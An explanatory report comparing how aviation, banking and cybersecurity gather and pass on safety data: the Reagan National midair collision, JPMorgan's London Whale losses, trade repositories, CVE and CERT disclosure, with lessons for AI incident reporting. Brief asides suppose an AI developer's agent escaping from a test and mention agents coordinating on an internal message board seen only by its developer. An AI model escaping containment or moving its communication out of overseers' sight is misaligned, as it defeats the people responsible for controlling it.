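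Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline's employees report mistakes to their own company. A committee of managers, union representatives and regulators decides whether to accept each report, and turns down those that involve crimes, substance abuse, gross negligence or deliberate falsehoods. Nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, and the law protects it from public disclosure. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, ATSAP.

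Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines download data from their planes' recorders and look for unusual events, such as warnings from the collision-avoidance system, so it doesn't depend on people reporting candidly.

Airlines can send both kinds of data to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which started in 2007. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, removes identities, combines the data with other records such as radar, and gives participants charts of the results. An airline can see how it compares with the others.

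ASIAS doesn't evaluate individual events, and PSA Airlines, which operated the jet in the collision, waited three to six months for new data to appear in the pool. The NTSB can ask ASIAS only about specific airline accidents, so its investigators can't search the pool for patterns that might cause the next one. ASIAS's board has to approve every request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the answer.

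These rules protect the airlines, which may well be why so many of them joined. The Army wasn't a member, although its helicopters flew close to the airlines' planes every day.

### What happened on 29 January

The jet was landing at Reagan National just before 9 p.m. A controller had asked its crew to switch to runway 33, whose approach crosses the Potomac. The helicopter was flying south along the river on helicopter Route 4, which had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Even at that height, a helicopter over the eastern bank would have been about 75 feet below a plane on a normal approach to runway 33.

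The helicopter's crew told the controller they could see the plane and would keep clear of it, but they were probably looking at the wrong lights. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeters had probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within the permitted error, so the crew would have thought they were below the altitude limit.

### What the records contained

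The NTSB set up a separate group to establish what safety data had existed before the collision and who could see it. These are its main counts for the area around the airport:

| Source | What it counted | Average | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters, 2020–24 | 17.9 a year | airlines, ASIAS |
| ATSAP | controllers' voluntary reports of the same, 2011–23 | 2.1 a year | FAA, ASIAS |
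| Mandatory reports | controllers' compulsory reports of the same, 2013–24 | 8.2 a year | FAA, ASIAS |
| ASRS | published reports of the same, 1988–2024 | 0.9 a year | anyone |
| Army system | near misses, 2019–25 | none | Army |
| FOQA | orders to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021–24 | 1.6 a month | airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar, analysed by ASIAS | planes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet, 2021–24 | 390 a month | FAA, ASIAS |
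| Radar, from the FAA's PDARS system | planes within 500 feet of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4, 2018–25 | 5.6 a month | FAA |

The NTSB concluded that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year. It couldn't get an exact total by adding the counts from each reporting system, because a pilot and a controller may have reported the same event. Those counts add up to about 29 a year, so the true number of reported events was probably between 18 and 29. Some of that uncertainty comes from de-identification, since the NTSB got only summaries of the ASAP and ATSAP reports and couldn't match them up.

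These reports were also easy to overlook. The 85 ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters were among 16,116 ASAP reports about the airport, or one in 190. Among the controllers' mandatory reports, the proportion was one in 1,900.

Radar data doesn't have this problem, but summaries of it lose important qualifications. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the slides for the NTSB's public meeting, Price (2026) wrote that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded altitude limits at least once. In the full report, the figure covers only one segment of the route, which included the collision site, between January 2024 and January 2025. Of the 523 flights through that segment, 260 were too high at some point, but only 17% of all recorded positions were too high.

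The same slides give an average of 15 collision-avoidance orders a month but omit the fact that many of them didn't involve helicopters. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases behind that average, and it was a helicopter in 56 of those 123.

Even the full report seems to be missing two years of PDARS data, perhaps 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had cut traffic. Its averages are for January 2018 to February 2025, which is 86 months, but its totals fit those averages only if the data cover 62 months.

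### What the 15,214 events were

In March 2025 the NTSB said there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial planes and helicopters near the airport in just over three years. FlightGlobal quoted NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system". Readers could easily have thought that pilots had reported 15,000 near misses.

They hadn't. According to the final report, the count came from radar, and it included every time a plane and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. With tighter limits of 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically, the count falls to 210. At 1,500 feet and 200 feet, it falls to 85. (The number of ASAP reports about close calls also happens to be 85, but it has nothing to do with this count.)

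The later estimates conflicted with the early one because analysts had used different distances, dates, areas and data, so they could all have been right. But how well voluntary reporting seemed to work depends heavily on which count is used. Pilots filed about one ASAP report for every 260 encounters in the widest radar count, or about one for every four if only the 210 closer encounters are counted.

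Controllers normally had to keep planes and helicopters at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. They could allow less distance if a pilot or controller could see the other aircraft and keep the two apart, a practice called visual separation. All 15,214 encounters were closer than the normal minimum, so they show how heavily the airport relied on pilots and controllers watching for other aircraft. They don't show how often two aircraft nearly collided, because the radar data don't record whether anyone was using visual separation.

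The FAA defined a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft were less than 500 feet apart, or a pilot or other crew member reported a collision hazard. But it had no standard way to define or track close encounters across its data. One likely reason is that it had built its data systems for different purposes. PDARS, for example, was mainly for studying how efficiently traffic moved. Visual separation also had no minimum distance, so there was no obvious threshold for deciding when a pass was dangerous.

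### Why nobody put the warnings together

PSA Airlines had its own pilots' reports and recorder data but no access to the FAA's radar analyses. The recorder data couldn't replace those analyses, because the planes' collision-avoidance systems don't issue climb or descend instructions once a descending plane is below 900 feet. The systems still give a milder warning below that height, but about half of the commercial planes using the airport weren't set up to pass those warnings to FOQA, the recorder-data program. The airline's data therefore covered the risk least well where the helicopters flew closest to the runway.

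This also made the airport look safe in comparisons with others. It had 13.9 collision-avoidance orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. FAA officials had concluded that it wasn't an outlier for collision risk, using analyses that combined all of its traffic. Separating out the helicopters would have given a different result.

The FAA's staff had the opposite problem when they reviewed events one at a time. Software called ARIA flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers largely checked whether each encounter had complied with the rules, and they classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. An encounter that complies with the rules can still be one of hundreds at the same bend in the river. More aggregation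 would have helped here if analysts had grouped the events by place and type of aircraft.

Helicopter operators mostly didn't know they had triggered collision warnings in airliners. A helicopter without the same equipment gets no warning, and the FAA had no process for telling its operator afterwards. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

A former quality-control specialist at the airport's control tower told investigators that aircraft often got too close together, that staff mostly didn't report it, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she faced retaliation after raising safety problems, and she contacted the NTSB only after retiring. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that Homendy told a Senate hearing that many people had been afraid to talk to investigators, and that some witnesses faced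 retaliation even after everyone had promised not to retaliate.

But controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using ATSAP, and they had filed about 40 reports a year on all subjects. ATSAP, which protects people who report an event, did little for an analyst who kept telling her managers that the events formed a pattern.

The Army had almost no data. Its system held 24 near misses from October 2019 to February 2025, none around the airport, and pilots in the brigade concerned filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Yet military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport. The Army also didn't monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it didn't know how often they flew too high. Defence policy required this monitoring, but nobody had funded it.

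Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain why the Army pilots didn't file reports. Investigators found a generally non-punitive atmosphere in the units, and pilots said they could raise concerns with their superiors. Protection from punishment is evidently not enough by itself to get pilots to report. The interviewed pilots gave no reason for not filing, but research on other pilots suggests that the effort involved and doubts that anything will change can both discourage reporting.

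### Information loss or failure to act?

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, in the same area as the 2025 collision, a group of tower controllers proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33. Members of the group recalled the idea coming up again in later years. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no written record of the requests or of any reply.

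In 2022 the group made a more modest proposal to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The office that makes the charts turned it down because the FAA uses the term "hotspot" for aircraft moving on the ground.

No information was lost in this case. The people who knew the airport best correctly told the office what the danger was and where. The office rejected their warning because of a definition, although it could have used a different word on the chart.

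Another proposal failed even though it included figures. In May 2023, the FAA facility that guides planes towards the airport asked to cut arrivals on the main runway from 36 an hour to 32 in good weather. A tower manager said district managers called the request "too political". After the collision, the FAA cut the rate to 30.

The FAA also missed chances to look for the danger. Its rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but it could not produce a record of any. In 2023 and 2024, the tower dropped its requirements to log when and why supervisors had one controller handle both helicopters and planes, as they did on the night of the collision. A reviewer could have used that log to see how routine the practice had become.

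Failure to act seems to have been the larger problem at the FAA. The NTSB includes the FAA's failure to evaluate its data and act on recommendations in the probable cause, but lists the lack of data sharing only as a contributing factor. Better data might have made the controllers' proposals harder to refuse. A map of close encounters made from PDARS data after the collision shows a cluster around the site, but nobody had made one in time to attach it to the 2022 request. However, what happened to the arrivals request suggests that evidence alone might not have been enough.

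For the Army and the airlines, information loss mattered more. The Army didn't know about its habit of flying too high, so it couldn't correct it, and PSA's safety staff couldn't warn pilots about a risk missing from their data. Both would have had good reasons to act if told, as the one helicopter operator that changed its procedures did.

Confidentiality explains only part of this. It limited what investigators could get from the airlines' reports and may have made it harder to tell operators about their own close calls. But the most revealing evidence was radar data that the government already held, which the FAA could have analysed without relying on anyone to report candidly.

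### What the NTSB asked for, and what the FAA has done

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in January 2026. In letters to the FAA and the Army that February, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days. The recommendations that bear most on data and reporting are:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them with their locations.
- It should promptly tell everyone involved in a near collision or a collision-avoidance order, while the data still exist.
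- The Transportation Department's inspector general should audit data sharing at every air traffic control facility, and the FAA should then make sure that outside operators take part.
- Towers should again log when and why they combine control positions.
- The Army should monitor its helicopters' flight data, find out why pilots don't file reports, and run flight safety separately from workplace health and safety.

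The public database is probably the most valuable of these. Because it could use radar data, it wouldn't expose pilots who had reported their own mistakes, so the FAA could publish it without weakening ASRS or ASAP. Outsiders could also use it to look for patterns the FAA had missed.

In August 2025, meanwhile, the FAA proposed extending confidentiality to voluntary reports that companies submit to two other safety programmes, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Wants Some Aviation Safety Information Kept Under Wraps* (2025), though it could still release anonymised summaries. The two policies are compatible, because the government can publish what it measures itself while protecting what it can learn only if people are willing to share it.

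The FAA quickly closed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 after the collision and removed it from the charts in March 2025. It also used data on close encounters to look for conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports. It told the NTSB that it had made a separate, in-depth analysis of Reagan National, but hadn't handed it over by the time the NTSB published its final report. In December 2025 the FAA's administrator announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, intended to spot risks sooner.

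The FAA was slower to define a close call. Homendy told the Senate in February 2026 that the agency was starting to evaluate its data but still hadn't produced a simple definition. Five months later she wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that "we are no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps behind the collision. By September the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, as Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reports. One of the 11 concerned equipment that would show pilots the aircraft around them.

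Skores (2026) reported in August that aircraft were still getting too close together despite some changes (*A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter*). In a November report, the National Academies warned of continuing risks at Reagan National and called for stronger safety oversight, according to Ryan (2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

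## Banking: consolidated risk reports and trade data

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio that its regulator barely knew about, even though the regulator had about 65 examiners working inside the bank. Banks measure most of their risks in money, so they should find them easier to count than the FAA found close calls, for which it had no standard definition.

### How a banking group adds up its risks

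A large bank is a group of companies and trading desks spread over many countries. In consolidated reporting, the group adds up its units' positions, removes what the units owe each other, and sends supervisors totals and risk measures for the whole group. This can reveal risks that separate reports would not show. If ten subsidiaries each lend a modest amount to the same airline, the group's total lending to that airline may be far too high.

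Value at risk (VaR), a common risk measure, is a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty.

VaR can't be added across desks the way loans can, because two desks rarely have their worst days together. Suppose each desk has a VaR of $10 million and its results follow a bell curve centred on zero. If their results are unrelated, their combined VaR is √(10² + 10²), or about $14.1 million. If they always move together, it is $20 million, and if they always move in exactly opposite directions, it is zero.

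A supervisor who sees only a low combined figure can't tell whether the desks take little risk or take large risks that cancel out in the model. In the second case, the bank could lose a great deal if the model is wrong. JPMorgan's portfolio was an example, with huge bets on both sides of the credit market that were supposed to offset each other.

### What the London traders knew

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs the bank's trading losses from emails, recorded phone calls and internal documents. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. A few of its traders in London ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio's net size grew from $4 billion to $51 billion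 during 2011, and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. One of the traders, Bruno Iksil, made such large trades that people in the market called him the London Whale.

By late January, Iksil was warning his boss about the size of the positions. The portfolio lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, according to the bank's figures at the time.

Those figures were too low. These contracts don't trade on an exchange with a single public price, so the traders had to pick a value between what dealers would pay and what they would charge. They had generally used the midpoint, but during the first quarter they started choosing values that made the losses look smaller. A junior trader tracked the difference between the two methods in a spreadsheet. On 16 March, Iksil told the junior trader on a recorded call, "I can't keep this going." The reported loss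 for the year was $161 million that day, and would have been $593 million using midpoint values.

Every total that included the portfolio was therefore wrong, even if everyone after the traders added correctly. The bank's own price checkers found that midpoint values would have raised the first-quarter loss from $719 million to about $1.2 billion. They accepted the traders' values anyway, because most were within the range of dealers' quotes.

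The best evidence against the traders' figures came from the firms on the other side of their derivative trades, which had their own valuations. These firms disagreed with JPMorgan about how much collateral (money or securities pledged against losses) each side owed, and the disputes peaked at $690 million.

### How the reported risk fell by half

From January to April 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. In late February, a separate risk measure suggested that the office's portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager dismissed the numbers as "garbage". The eventual loss was close to that estimate, though partly by luck, since the portfolio kept growing afterward.

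One of the limits was on VaR. For four days in January, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million, and senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. On 27 January, the office switched to a new model. The office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders hadn't halved their risk.

Some of the reduction came from an arithmetic mistake. JPMorgan's internal task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one spreadsheet divided a change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a value rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet calculated 10/210, or 4.8%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility.

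In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million. An investor who had compared April's figure with the previous quarter's would have been comparing results from two different models without knowing it.

### What the regulator got, and didn't ask

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, received regular reports from JPMorgan.

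| Fact | Known inside the bank | Sent to the OCC before April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the portfolio | tripled in the first quarter | a statement in January that the bank planned to shrink it |
| Losses | daily figures | no separate figures for the portfolio in routine reports |
| Gap between reported and midpoint values | $432 million on 16 March | nothing |
| Breaches of limits | more than 330 by the end of April | notices of breaches |
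| New VaR model | VaR halved overnight | a notice predicting a 44% reduction |

The portfolio's losses would have been hard to spot in the totals. The $719 million that the traders admitted to for the first quarter was about 0.2% of the $350 billion the office managed.

But the OCC did receive notices of the breaches and the new model, and the subcommittee found that its examiners investigated neither. They could have asked which portfolio was causing the breaches, and whether the traders had reduced their positions or merely changed the formula. When some monthly reports from the investment office stopped arriving, nobody at the OCC noticed. The OCC had also told the office in 2010 to document its investment decisions better, but hadn't followed up.

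After newspapers reported on the Whale in early April, the examiners asked about the trades. The subcommittee described the bank's answers to the OCC's requests as "blanket assurances and unhelpful aggregate portfolio data". On 13 April, JPMorgan's chief financial officer told investors that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". The OCC at first considered the matter closed.

To prevent this, the OCC needed not just better aggregation but a separate line for the portfolio in the regular reports and an examiner who asked why that line was growing. The OCC at least had staff on site who could demand the trading records, while the California office that receives AI incident reports has only the company's short statement to start from.

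### Tracing a total back to its parts

During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks couldn't work out their total exposures fully, quickly or accurately, according to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published the principles in January 2013, two months before the Senate report. People in banking usually call them BCBS 239, after their document number.

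The principles cover how a bank governs its data, combines it, and reports the results to its managers. A bank should be able to produce accurate and complete figures for the whole group, break them down by business, company, region or type of asset, and do both quickly in a crisis.

Finding an error in a consolidated risk report depends on what bankers call data lineage, the ability to trace a figure from its origin to its final use. Suppose a banking group reports that it has lent $840 million to one airline. With good lineage, an analyst can see that $500 million came from New York, $240 million from London and $100 million from Singapore, and can open the Singapore figure to find the individual loans and any manual corrections. If one of those loans has already been repaid, she can remove it and recalculate the total. Without lineage, she may notice that $840 million looks too high but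 not know where to look for the mistake.

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives the latest published compliance scores, based on data from June 2022. Supervisors rated 31 of the world's most important banks, and only two complied fully with every principle. No principle had full compliance from all 31. The committee had expected compliance about seven years earlier.

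Most banks were at least "largely compliant" across the principles, meaning only minor work remains, so the results are better than "two out of 31" suggests. Average scores had improved since 2017 but were mixed compared with 2019, and scores for timeliness and for the accuracy of risk reports had fallen. The Basel Committee notes that some supervisors had started inspecting banks more closely, so part of the decline may reflect better detection of old problems. METR's closer look at Anthropic's monitoring made it harder to compare AI companies for the same reason.

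The progress report also loses information through anonymity. It lists the 31 banks but not their individual scores, so readers know that two banks comply fully but not which of the 465 possible pairs they are. A depositor or investor can't learn whether JPMorgan is one of the two. The loss matters less because the banks' supervisors, who can order improvements, do know the individual scores.

Old and incompatible computer systems are one reason for the slow progress. The Basel Committee also blames banks' boards for giving the work too little money and attention, and suggests that supervisors consider tougher penalties, such as making a bank hold more capital. The Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (January 2026) reported that tracing data from start to finish was still difficult and that some banks struggled to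 produce accurate reports at short notice. It recommends practising such reports in good times.

### Two trade repositories, one trade

Even a bank with perfect records has records of only its own trades, so regulators need records from many firms to work out who would lose money if a particular bank failed. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives (those traded privately instead of on an exchange) to trade repositories, which are companies or public bodies that collect records of trades and make them available to regulators.

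The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported that 25 trade repositories in 11 jurisdictions were operating or about to open by September 2014 (FSB, 2014). Regulators had the data they had asked for, but it was spread across these repositories, under different rules and often in different formats.

Adding up the totals from different trade repositories can count the same trade twice. Suppose Bank A sells Bank B $100 million of protection against a company's default. Bank A reports the trade to a repository in New York and Bank B reports it to one in London, as their local laws require. Bank A also sells $50 million of protection to Bank C, which is reported only in New York. The two repositories' totals add up to $250 million, although the banks traded only $150 million of protection.

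| Trade | New York | London | Actual amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells to B | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| A sells to C | $50 million | – | $50 million |
| Total | $150 million | $100 million | $150 million |

Someone with only the two totals would add them and get $250 million. They may suspect that some trades appear twice but can't tell how many. The true amount could be anything from $150 million, if the New York total includes every London trade, to $250 million, if it includes none. The NTSB had the same problem with close calls near Reagan National Airport.

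An analyst with the individual records could match trades that were reported to two repositories. This is easy if both repositories use the same transaction number. Otherwise she can look for records with the same parties, terms and time, but she will sometimes be wrong. Once a repository has summed its trades into positions, nobody can remove the duplicates from the sums, according to the February 2014 consultation draft of the FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data*.

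Central clearing may also double a total without anyone taking a new position. In a cleared trade, a clearing house steps between the two banks, so A's $100 million contract with B becomes one contract between A and the clearing house and one between the clearing house and B. Some jurisdictions record this as a change to the original trade, and others as the end of one trade and the start of new ones.

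### Netting and masked names

Netting means subtracting what a firm has sold from what it has bought. Suppose New York's records show Bank A selling $100 million of protection on a company, and London's show it buying $80 million on the same company. If these are different trades, A's net position is $20 million and its gross position is $180 million. Both figures are correct, and a regulator needs both. The net figure shows roughly how much A would lose if the company defaulted and everybody paid what they owed.

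If A bought its $80 million of protection from a bank that then fails, A could still owe the full $100 million. A repository that passes on only the net $20 million has removed the fact that matters most in a crisis. (Collateral reduces this risk, but some repositories don't record it.)

Privacy rules can make it impossible to match trades across repositories. Many regulators have a right to see names only for firms in their own country, so the repositories have to mask the others. If a repository in New York labels a bank "1234" and one in London labels it "ABCD", an analyst can't tell that the two sets of trades belong to the same bank. If the repositories remove the names entirely, she can't calculate any firm's position or reliably remove duplicates. The FSB notes that they would also have to remove the transaction numbers, because those contain codes that identify the firms.

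The FSB preferred to describe a middle way as partial anonymisation, in which every repository uses the same code for the same firm. An analyst can then add up each firm's trades and map who depends on whom without learning anyone's name. This protects less than it seems to, since a code attached to the largest seller of protection on French government debt may not hide the bank for long. (Cryptographic methods can also combine some confidential data without showing anyone the individual records.)

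The same weakness would be worse for AI incidents, because there are only a handful of companies, and a code's long history would make it easy to guess which one it stands for.

### What the 2014 study concluded

The FSB compared three ways for regulators to combine the repositories' data:

- a central database that collects copies of the records
- a central index that finds records in the repositories and combines them when a regulator asks
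- separate collection by each regulator, which then does its own matching

Only the third option was available at the time. According to the FSB, the final study found the first two "highly preferable" because regulators working separately could meet only part of their needs. No single regulator had access to all the repositories. A regulator allowed to see foreign trades only with the names masked couldn't do the masking itself, because it would have to see the names first.

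The FSB distinguishes between gathering records and summing them. A central body can collect trades and remove duplicates while keeping each trade separate. It can then give a supervisor the trades of the bank she oversees, with the parties named, and give a central bank only market totals. If the body received only totals, it could not serve either of them properly.

The legal obstacles were considerable. The draft lists Brazil, India, Russia and Turkey as places where repositories could send data only to national authorities. Some laws also let repositories share data only for certain purposes, but a repository sending its records to a central database every night wouldn't know who would later use them or why.

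The final study considered common identifiers for firms, products and transactions critical, whichever option regulators chose. But it also recommended that work on the central mechanism not wait for them, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) reports. That makes sense, because the legal changes would take years anyway. International standards for the transaction and product identifiers followed in 2017. No global mechanism of the kind the study preferred seems to exist, so regulators still rely largely on national systems and agreements with each other.

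Regulators may also have records they can't use. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, said in a speech that the agency's staff could not find the London Whale in their data files. Firms had sent the data in such inconsistent formats that the agency's software couldn't handle it.

Duplicate reports could have been useful in the JPMorgan case, because the bank's traders could choose their own valuations but not those of the firms on the other side of the trades. An analyst measuring the size of the market has to remove one of the two records of each trade, but one checking whether a bank is hiding losses should keep both and compare the valuations.

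### From totals to single loans

Regulators have increasingly asked banks for a separate record of each loan or trade. The Basel Committee found that after the pandemic and other shocks, some banks had also started projects to collect transaction-level data directly from their local companies instead of receiving totals.

With data on individual loans, supervisors don't have to predict every question in advance. Suppose a supervisor wants to know how much banks have lent against offices in one city on loans due within two years. If she has only totals by industry and country, she has to write a new form, wait for each bank to respond and hope they all interpret it the same way. If she has a record of each loan, including its location and due date, she can add up the amounts herself that afternoon.

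The European Central Bank's AnaCredit database, which started collecting data in 2018, works this way for loans to companies and other organisations. It covers borrowers who owe a bank at least €25,000 or could draw that much from it. It excludes loans to private individuals, which protects households' privacy but makes the database of little use for questions about mortgages.

Austria went further by changing who prepares the reports. Its largest banking groups own a company called Austrian Reporting Services, or AuRep, which they founded in 2014. The process has four steps:

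1. The banks and the Austrian central bank agree on a common format for describing loans, deposits and other contracts.
2. Each bank fills in that format, which the Austrians call the "basic cube", from its own computer systems.
3. AuRep's software applies the same rules to every bank's records and produces tables called "smart cubes", some with separate loans and some with totals.
4. The central bank receives the smart cubes and can sort them in many ways, for example by country, currency or type of borrower.

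The basic cubes stay on the banks' side, so the central bank does not have full access to the banks' records. But it knows the format and the rules for turning the records into its tables, and the same rules apply to every bank. If a figure looks odd, it can ask for the records behind it. A regulator reading a lawyer's summary of an AI incident has no such rules for working back to the underlying records.

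The reporting companies own AuRep, which would normally be a reason to distrust it as an intermediary, but the danger seems smaller than with an industry association that decides case by case what to pass on, because the central bank helps set the rules and can still inspect the banks. A bank that wanted to mislead would have to put false data into its own basic cube. AuRep would then process that data correctly, just as JPMorgan's staff could correctly add up the traders' flattering prices.

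### The cost of keeping the detail

Banks have to clean up old data, connect systems that came from different mergers, and keep every record up to date. In *Transforming data collection from the UK financial sector* (2020), the Bank of England cited an estimate that regulatory reporting cost UK banks between £2 billion and £4.5 billion a year. The estimate covers all regulatory reporting, so it doesn't show how much granular reporting adds to the cost.

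Banks can save working time by sharing the programming of a new reporting rule. Suppose 100 banks each spend 200 working days programming the rule, for a total of 20,000 days. If one shared company spends 400 days programming it and each bank spends 30 days preparing its data, the total is 3,400 days. However, a mistake in the shared software will affect all 100 banks in the same direction. If the banks used separate software, a supervisor might notice a mistake because one bank's figure differed from the rest.

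The European Banking Authority estimated in 2021 that a package of changes to its reporting rules could cut small banks' reporting costs by 15–24%. Those savings would come mostly from simpler and better-coordinated requirements, not from loan-level data, so they are weak evidence of whether a system like AuRep pays for itself. The case for it is strongest where supervisors often ask new questions, because they can query existing records at almost no cost to the banks instead of making every bank pay to fill in a new form.

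Supervisors also carry a burden, because they need people who can find mistakes in millions of records and must protect a database that thieves and commercial rivals would want to read. The Basel Committee found that banks' use of AI and advanced automation for combining risk data was still at an early stage in January 2026, partly because the software needs good data.

### Dollars add up and AI incidents don't

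A bank can add a $5 million loss on one trading desk to a $3 million loss on another and report an $8 million loss, because both are in dollars. If one AI developer's agent escapes from a test and another's model gives someone part of a recipe for a toxin, a regulator who sees only a total of two incidents learns almost nothing about how much danger there was. Converting both into expected harm would give them a common unit, but it would require probabilities that nobody knows, and two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

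AI risks also don't net out the way trading profits and losses can. A thousand uneventful test runs don't reverse a model's escape, so a developer's average safety score could improve while its worst problem got worse.

Risk figures expressed in money are less dependable than they look. JPMorgan's value at risk (VaR), for example, halved without a matching change in the trades. A severity score for AI incidents would be even easier to change in this way. If a developer switches to a new scoring method, a regulator should ask it to score the same incidents under both methods for a while. The regulator should also keep the incident descriptions so that someone else can rescore them.

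Another difference is that every derivative has a second party with its own records and an interest in getting the value right. When an agent misbehaves inside the company that built it, usually only that company has the logs. Hugging Face could publish its own account in July 2026 because it was the victim, but nobody outside OpenAI had a record of the agents' message board in May.

Common identifiers would carry over to AI fairly well, because they don't depend on a common unit. If a developer, the victim and three state agencies all used the same identifier for an incident, an analyst could count it once and read all five accounts together.

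## Cybersecurity: vulnerability and incident reports passed through CERTs

Since 1999, the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has given each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a researcher, a manufacturer and a hospital's IT department can tell when they mean the same one. But the people who pass on reports of flaws deliberately withhold a lot, because criminals can use a description of an unrepaired flaw to break in.

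Many reports of security flaws and attacks go through a computer emergency response team (CERT), which helps to deal with the problems and warns the people at risk. The first, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, opened in 1988 after a self-copying program crippled thousands of computers. The university owns the name as a trademark, so EU law uses CSIRT, for computer security incident response team. A team may serve a whole country or a single company.

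### One flaw, from finder to user

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular file-transfer program lets anyone download files without a password. She has working attack code, a list of the versions she tested, and a scan showing 3,000 vulnerable servers. The developer ignores her emails, so on 2 March she reports the flaw to CERT/CC.

As coordinator, CERT/CC looks for the right person at the manufacturer and for other products that contain the same code. It gives the manufacturers the technical details and the name of the person who reported the flaw, unless she objects. Its standard policy is to wait until 45 days after the first report, here 16 April, and then tell the public whether or not a patch exists, though it can move the date in unusual cases. Without a deadline, a manufacturer could keep the flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

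The manufacturer writes a patch and reserves a CVE number. Until publication, anyone who looks up the number sees only that somebody has reserved it.

On 16 April the manufacturer releases the patch and the CVE record becomes public. The record contains a short description, the vulnerable versions, the type of flaw and a link to the manufacturer's notice. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies the record. Traditionally, NVD analysts then add a severity score and the product's name in a standard format. Scanning software uses that name to check whether an organisation has the product installed.

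| Detail | When the public gets it | Why not sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw, vulnerable versions | 16 April | attackers would start looking for it |
| Attack code | weeks later, or never | users need time to install the patch |
| List of 3,000 servers | never | it is a list of targets |
| How the mistake got into the code | seldom | the form doesn't ask, and the answer may be embarrassing |

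Withholding the attack code delays attackers less than one might expect, because they can compare the patched program with the old one and see what the manufacturer changed. Users who put off installing the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

### Embargoes and the Traffic Light Protocol

An embargo is an agreement among people who know about a flaw not to publish it before a certain date. Embargoes get harder to keep as more companies join. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system and started working out the reason, so the companies published on 3 January. Intel had told some large customers in advance but had not told US-CERT, the US government's cybersecurity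 response team. US-CERT therefore had no time to prepare. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, has been trying a compromise since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the product's name and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details, so users at least know a patch should be coming.

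For information that they share before or instead of publishing it, many teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The sender puts one of five labels on a document:

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | nobody |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | colleagues who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | colleagues and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | the wider security community, but not the public |
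| TLP:CLEAR | anyone |

Suppose a security company that protects 200 clinics receives a warning marked AMBER+STRICT. Its analysts can read how the attack works, but they can't tell the clinics about it. Under plain AMBER they could. The company can ask the sender to relax the label, but this takes time and is difficult if an intermediary has removed the sender's name.

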